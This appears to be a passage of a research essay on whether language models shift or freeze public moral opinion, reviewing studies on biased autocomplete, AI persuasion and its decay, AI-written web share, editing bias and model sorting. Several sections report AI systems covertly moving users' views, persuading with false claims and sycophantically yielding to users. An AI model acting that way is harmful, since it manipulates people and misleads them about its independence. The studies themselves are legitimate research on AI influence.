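Updating a stance through search is harder. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help write a letter telling their brother that they won't attend his wedding to another man. The request doesn't call for a search. A model with the outlook of 2005 might write the letter as an ordinary refusal, while a model with a later outlook might ask whether the writer has thought about how the letter will affect the relationship. The difference comes from what each model treats as normal, which a user wouldn't think to look up.

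Even when the model searches, it generates the search terms, selects which pages to rely on and writes the summary. It could report the latest poll accurately and still show its old lean in everything else. Researchers could check this by asking one model the same moral questions with search on and off, on subjects where opinion has changed since its cutoff. If search brought the model's own answers closer to current opinion, it would partly replace retraining.

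Access to recent text through web search would help with moral stagnation but would also speed up the feedback loop. An op-ed written with a chatbot normally takes months to enter a new training corpus, but through search it can influence another user's answer within days. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, freezing the AI breaks the loop, but a frozen language model with web search still takes in what its users publish. A developer who wanted to break the loop would therefore have to control what the language model reads as well as when it is retrained.

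## Evidence on whether people and web text move towards the models

The age of a model's stances only matters if people move towards them. In the worked model, k is the share of the gap between the public and the language model that the public closes each year, and its value was a guess. Experiments give only indirect evidence about k. They mostly measure how far people move in one sitting with an AI, though a recent one also checked how much of the change remained months later.

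### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant, biased for or against social media, that suggested how to continue their sentences. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say they shared its opinion, which suggests they weren't just accepting its sentences to save effort.

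A larger study followed in March 2026, with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some got biased autocomplete suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Roughly three quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A chatbot-style disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

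Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The article adds that a fixed list of the same arguments had less effect than the interactive suggestions. An essay by one of these users would contain none of the model's words, so a detector of machine writing would miss the model's influence on it.

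In both studies the researchers chose the bias and made it strong. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies how people write with an assistant that takes a definite stance on social media, treats such an assistant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. Ordinary assistants also have political and moral biases, but presumably weaker ones, so they would probably shift opinions by less than half a point. Participants gave their opinions soon after writing, so the studies don't show how long the change lasts.

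### Conversations meant to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long persuasion lasts. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

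| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

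In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the three policy experiments re-rated their views, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, an AI had persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group gave. When participants received another pound four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable. The team hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but in the policy experiments people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

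So a 15-minute conversation with a persuasive AI slightly shifts people's policy views for most of a year. The effect might be smaller for moral convictions, and ordinary chatbots aren't usually instructed to win the argument. The effect could also depend on what people believe about the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, in short conversations where it tried to correct misconceptions about economics. The disclaimer in the autocomplete experiments had no such effect, so telling people that a model is partisan may reduce its influence more than telling them it is fallible.

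### From one conversation to a yearly rate

We could roughly estimate k from the 1.9-point shift. If someone starts at 50 on the scale and the AI argues for 100, a lasting shift of 1.9 points closes 3.8% of the gap, so one such conversation a year would make k about 0.04. If the person had one every month, and each closed 3.8% of the remaining gap, k would be about 0.37. In the worked model, the lower value leads to a modest delay, while at the higher value the models influence people more than their own experience does.

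Which is closer depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research. A second conversation about assisted dying might raise new arguments, or it might repeat arguments the person has already discounted.

The shape of the decline matters too, and two measurements can't show it. Both would fit an effect that halves every 3.6 months. Someone who had one such conversation a year for ten years would then be only about 1.4 points from their original view a year after the last one. But both would fit equally well if most of the effect disappeared within weeks and the last 1.9 points were permanent, in which case the same person would have moved 19 points.

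*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence on repetition from a much simpler task. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Each time, they then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed, and the interaction made their judgements more biased. People have less reason to defend a first impression of some faces than a view on abortion, so these results are weak evidence about the size of k for moral questions.

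Finally, k is an average over the whole public, including people who never discuss such things with a chatbot. It also has to be a net effect, so if a chatbot replaces a conversation with a friend who would have argued just as well for the same thing, it has changed nothing. In the policy experiments, the persuaders all argued for the same side of each proposal. But a chatbot that argues for whatever its users ask for would push them in different directions, and much of its influence would cancel out in the average.

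### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share is growing faster each year.

Detectors make two kinds of error, and the estimate corrects for both. The share of pages that a detector flags is:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

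Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. In a 2020 crawl with no AI text, it would flag 5% of pages. The study's uncorrected figures include false positives of this kind, and are well above the corrected ones for the years before commercial language models. In a crawl where the true share is 24%, the same detector would flag 25.4%, which is nearly right because the AI pages it misses almost offset the human pages it wrongly flags.

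The correction depends on accurate estimates of the detector's error rates. If the detector catches only 70% of what the newest models write, then the same 25.4% of pages being flagged would mean a true share of 31%. The narrow interval doesn't necessarily cover this possibility, which becomes more likely as developers make their models' writing harder to recognise.

A crawl can also contain pages from before ChatGPT. If those pages made up half of it, about 47% of the newer pages would contain AI text. In Hardt's calculation, that would still leave plenty of fresh human text. A developer who trained only on the newest pages each time would reduce a model's error to a tenth in about three rounds, compared with 22 rounds when models write 90% of the text. In the worked model, if a quarter of the corpus were model text, the effective age of a stance would rise from 6.25 years to 8.3, and opinion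 would move by 0.82 points a year instead of 0.92. At today's measured levels, AI text would slow moral change somewhat but wouldn't stop it.

Much AI text contains no moral stance for later models to learn. *SnapJudge* (2026) flags 17.6% of a sample of mathematical proofs on the preprint server arXiv as AI-generated by August 2026. It flags only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT, so nearly all of the flagged proofs should be genuine cases. But AI-written proofs won't teach the next model anything about assisted dying. For moral stances, we would want the AI share of opinion pieces, sermons and forum arguments, which could be well above or below one in four.

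The calculations also assume that every human-written page is independent of the models and that every AI-written page expresses the model's opinion. The autocomplete experiments undermine the first assumption, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) complicates the second. In its main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned one of these into a finished paragraph, and participants had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and the typical edit left about 96% of the text the same.

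A person supplied the opinion in these paragraphs and approved the result, so the views are not purely the AI's. But where the AI had only a rating to work from, the reasons came from the model. A corpus of such paragraphs might record fairly accurately how many people favour assisted dying while containing mostly a few models' reasons for favouring it. It would lack new arguments that people might have thought of while writing, and those arguments matter for moral change.

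### Words are not moral views

People also pick up language from models without using them to write. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Speakers began to use words that models overuse, such as "delve", "realm" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts. Some may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, but the researchers think people imitate the models unconsciously, as they imitate one another.

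The recordings show that models' influence extends to speech, where nobody would run a detector of AI text, but they don't show that anyone's morals have changed. A preacher who now says he will "delve into" a passage about marriage may still hold the same view of marriage as he did in 2020. Hiromu Yakura, one of the researchers, says that a shift in language can go on to reshape thinking, but word counts can't establish that.

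Some words come closer to expressing a moral stance. "Assisted dying" and "assisted suicide" refer to much the same thing, and a person who switches from one to the other may have begun to see it differently. If models strongly preferred one term, and speakers adopted it while polls didn't change, we would know that wording had changed ahead of opinion. Counting uses of "delve" can't separate changes in wording from changes in opinion, because using the word doesn't express a moral position.

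The same article reports one change in moral behaviour, though not towards a model's views. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Players who thought their decisions would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, because they wanted to teach it what was fair. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. If people who rate chatbot answers behave similarly, a model trained on their ratings will learn a stricter morality than the raters normally practise.

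### A biased editor in a social network

A model can move opinion by editing what people write to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to draft or improve social media posts while keeping the author's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

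The models changed the opinions anyway. When Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it made them less favourable to atheism and more favourable to every other topic. Models from other companies mostly had similar biases, perhaps because they learned from much the same internet text. The direction in which a model shifted posts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked. The models expressed a positive view of atheism, for example, but still tended to edit posts against it, so a developer who tests only a model's stated opinions could miss the bias in its editing.

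Gemma 3 moved posts on feminism in one direction overall, which in the worked model is a lean (b) rather than an exaggeration (g). A model that exaggerated would have made supporters sound more supportive and opponents more hostile. There is little direct evidence on whether models exaggerate majority views. The closest is a retraining experiment by Kovač and colleagues, in which political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the human text.

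The next part of the argument is mathematics. Each person has an innate opinion and never entirely gives it up. At every step, a share σ of their opinion (their stubbornness) comes from that innate view, and the rest comes from what other people post. The AI edits every post, keeping a share c of the author's opinion and replacing the rest with its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and gives out as much influence as they take in, the AI shifts the final average opinion by:

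shift = one-off bias × (1 − σ) / (σ + (1 − σ)(1 − c))

The one-off bias is how much the AI changes people's innate opinions in a single edit, before anyone reacts. Suppose innate support for same-sex marriage averages 60%, the AI's neutral point is 80%, and c is 0.9. One edit then adds 2 points. The middle column of the table applies the formula. The last column extends it to a developer who keeps retraining, so that the neutral point stays 20 points ahead of the public's current average.

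| Stubbornness (σ) | Shift with a fixed model | Shift with constant retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.1 | 9.5 points | 18 points |

So drift can happen without retraining. If people are easily influenced, an edit worth 2 points moves the public by nearly 10, because each person reads edited posts, shifts a little, and then writes a post that the AI edits again. Retraining can nearly double this, but the drift still levels off, on the assumption that people's innate opinions keep pulling them back. A child who grows up reading edited posts may never form such opinions.

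Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated this on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the editing tendencies they had measured in Gemma 3. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI's edits favoured the smaller side. The posts and the network came from people, but the researchers simulated the users' opinions and reactions, so the 8.9 figure depends on how stubborn they made the simulated users.

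Tsirtsis and colleagues also found a quicker way to change a model's lean. X has a feature in which the model Grok explains a post, and the company publishes the instructions Grok receives. The researchers used these instructions to have Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's background claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. Most of the difference came from a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A company can therefore change what its users read about abortion by editing one sentence in the instructions, without any new training.

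### Different models for different audiences

The calculations so far cover one model, or several that lean the same way. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, consider what happens if people choose models that suit their politics and each model then learns from its own users.

The evidence that people sort themselves between models by party comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties' choices was about 10 percentage points at first and 20 in a later task, and 71% returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

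Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of the feedback by fine-tuning pairs of identical models on simulated ratings built from real survey answers. The audience was 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. Averaged over five runs, the copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 12% for a Mistral model. The average difference was in the expected political direction in every run for all three models.

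Some of this divergence is probably chance, because two copies can end up different even if they train on the same kind of feedback. A smaller experiment with an even smaller Qwen model helps to judge how much is due to chance. It replaced more and more of each copy's feedback with ratings from the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
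|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the copies had no political difference to learn, so the remaining 3.8%, which comes from a single run, is a rough guide to chance. In a version of the main experiment with gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral models diverged on only 3% to 4% of questions, which may be little more than noise. The 90-to-10 audiences were also a stress test, and Törnberg and colleagues don't present them as a description of the market.

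Törnberg and colleagues simulated the whole feedback loop with 5,000 artificial users and four models. Small initial differences between the models attracted slightly different audiences, whose feedback made the models more different, which in turn separated the audiences further. This happened only when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. Some plausible settings met these conditions and others didn't. The researchers haven't yet tested whether real people notice the differences that such feedback produces and choose between models accordingly.

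Models that move apart don't necessarily push people apart. Support for same-sex marriage is 87% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. If the parties were equally large and k were 0.1, a single model at 62% would pull each party 2.5 points a year towards the other. If there were two models, each matching the average opinion of its own audience, a 20-point gap between the parties in their choice of model would split each audience about 60 to 40. The models would then stand at 67% and 57%, and the pull would still be 2.4 points. With audiences split 90 to 10, the pull would fall to 0.9 points but would still bring the parties closer together. The models would have to be more partisan than their users to drive the parties further apart.

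### When the model gives way

A chatbot can also adapt to one person at a time. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far both sides moved in conversations between GPT-4o and people. Each of the 266 participants, all adults in the United States, got one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a statement against their view. For at least ten minutes, the other two groups debated GPT-4o, which had instructions to disagree with them. For one of these two groups, the instructions also included the person's background and opinions.

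The debaters changed their minds barely more than the readers did, by an extra 0.12 points on a five-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and 0.18 with the personalised one. Neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the larger effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the comparison group here had also read an opposing argument. Jiang and colleagues also had a much smaller sample and only asked for opinions straight afterwards.

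GPT-4o moved far more, by 1.2 points in the ordinary version and 1.5 in the personalised one. On average it ended up close to neutral, without changing sides. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much.

The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so its shift towards the user's view ends there unless a developer later trains on the exchange. A chatbot that gives way should shift its users' views less than the worked model assumes, which would mean a lower k and less shared drift. But the user may leave thinking they have persuaded an independent adviser. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, people become overconfident by counting their own opinions twice, and a compliant chatbot could have that effect within ten minutes, without any retraining.
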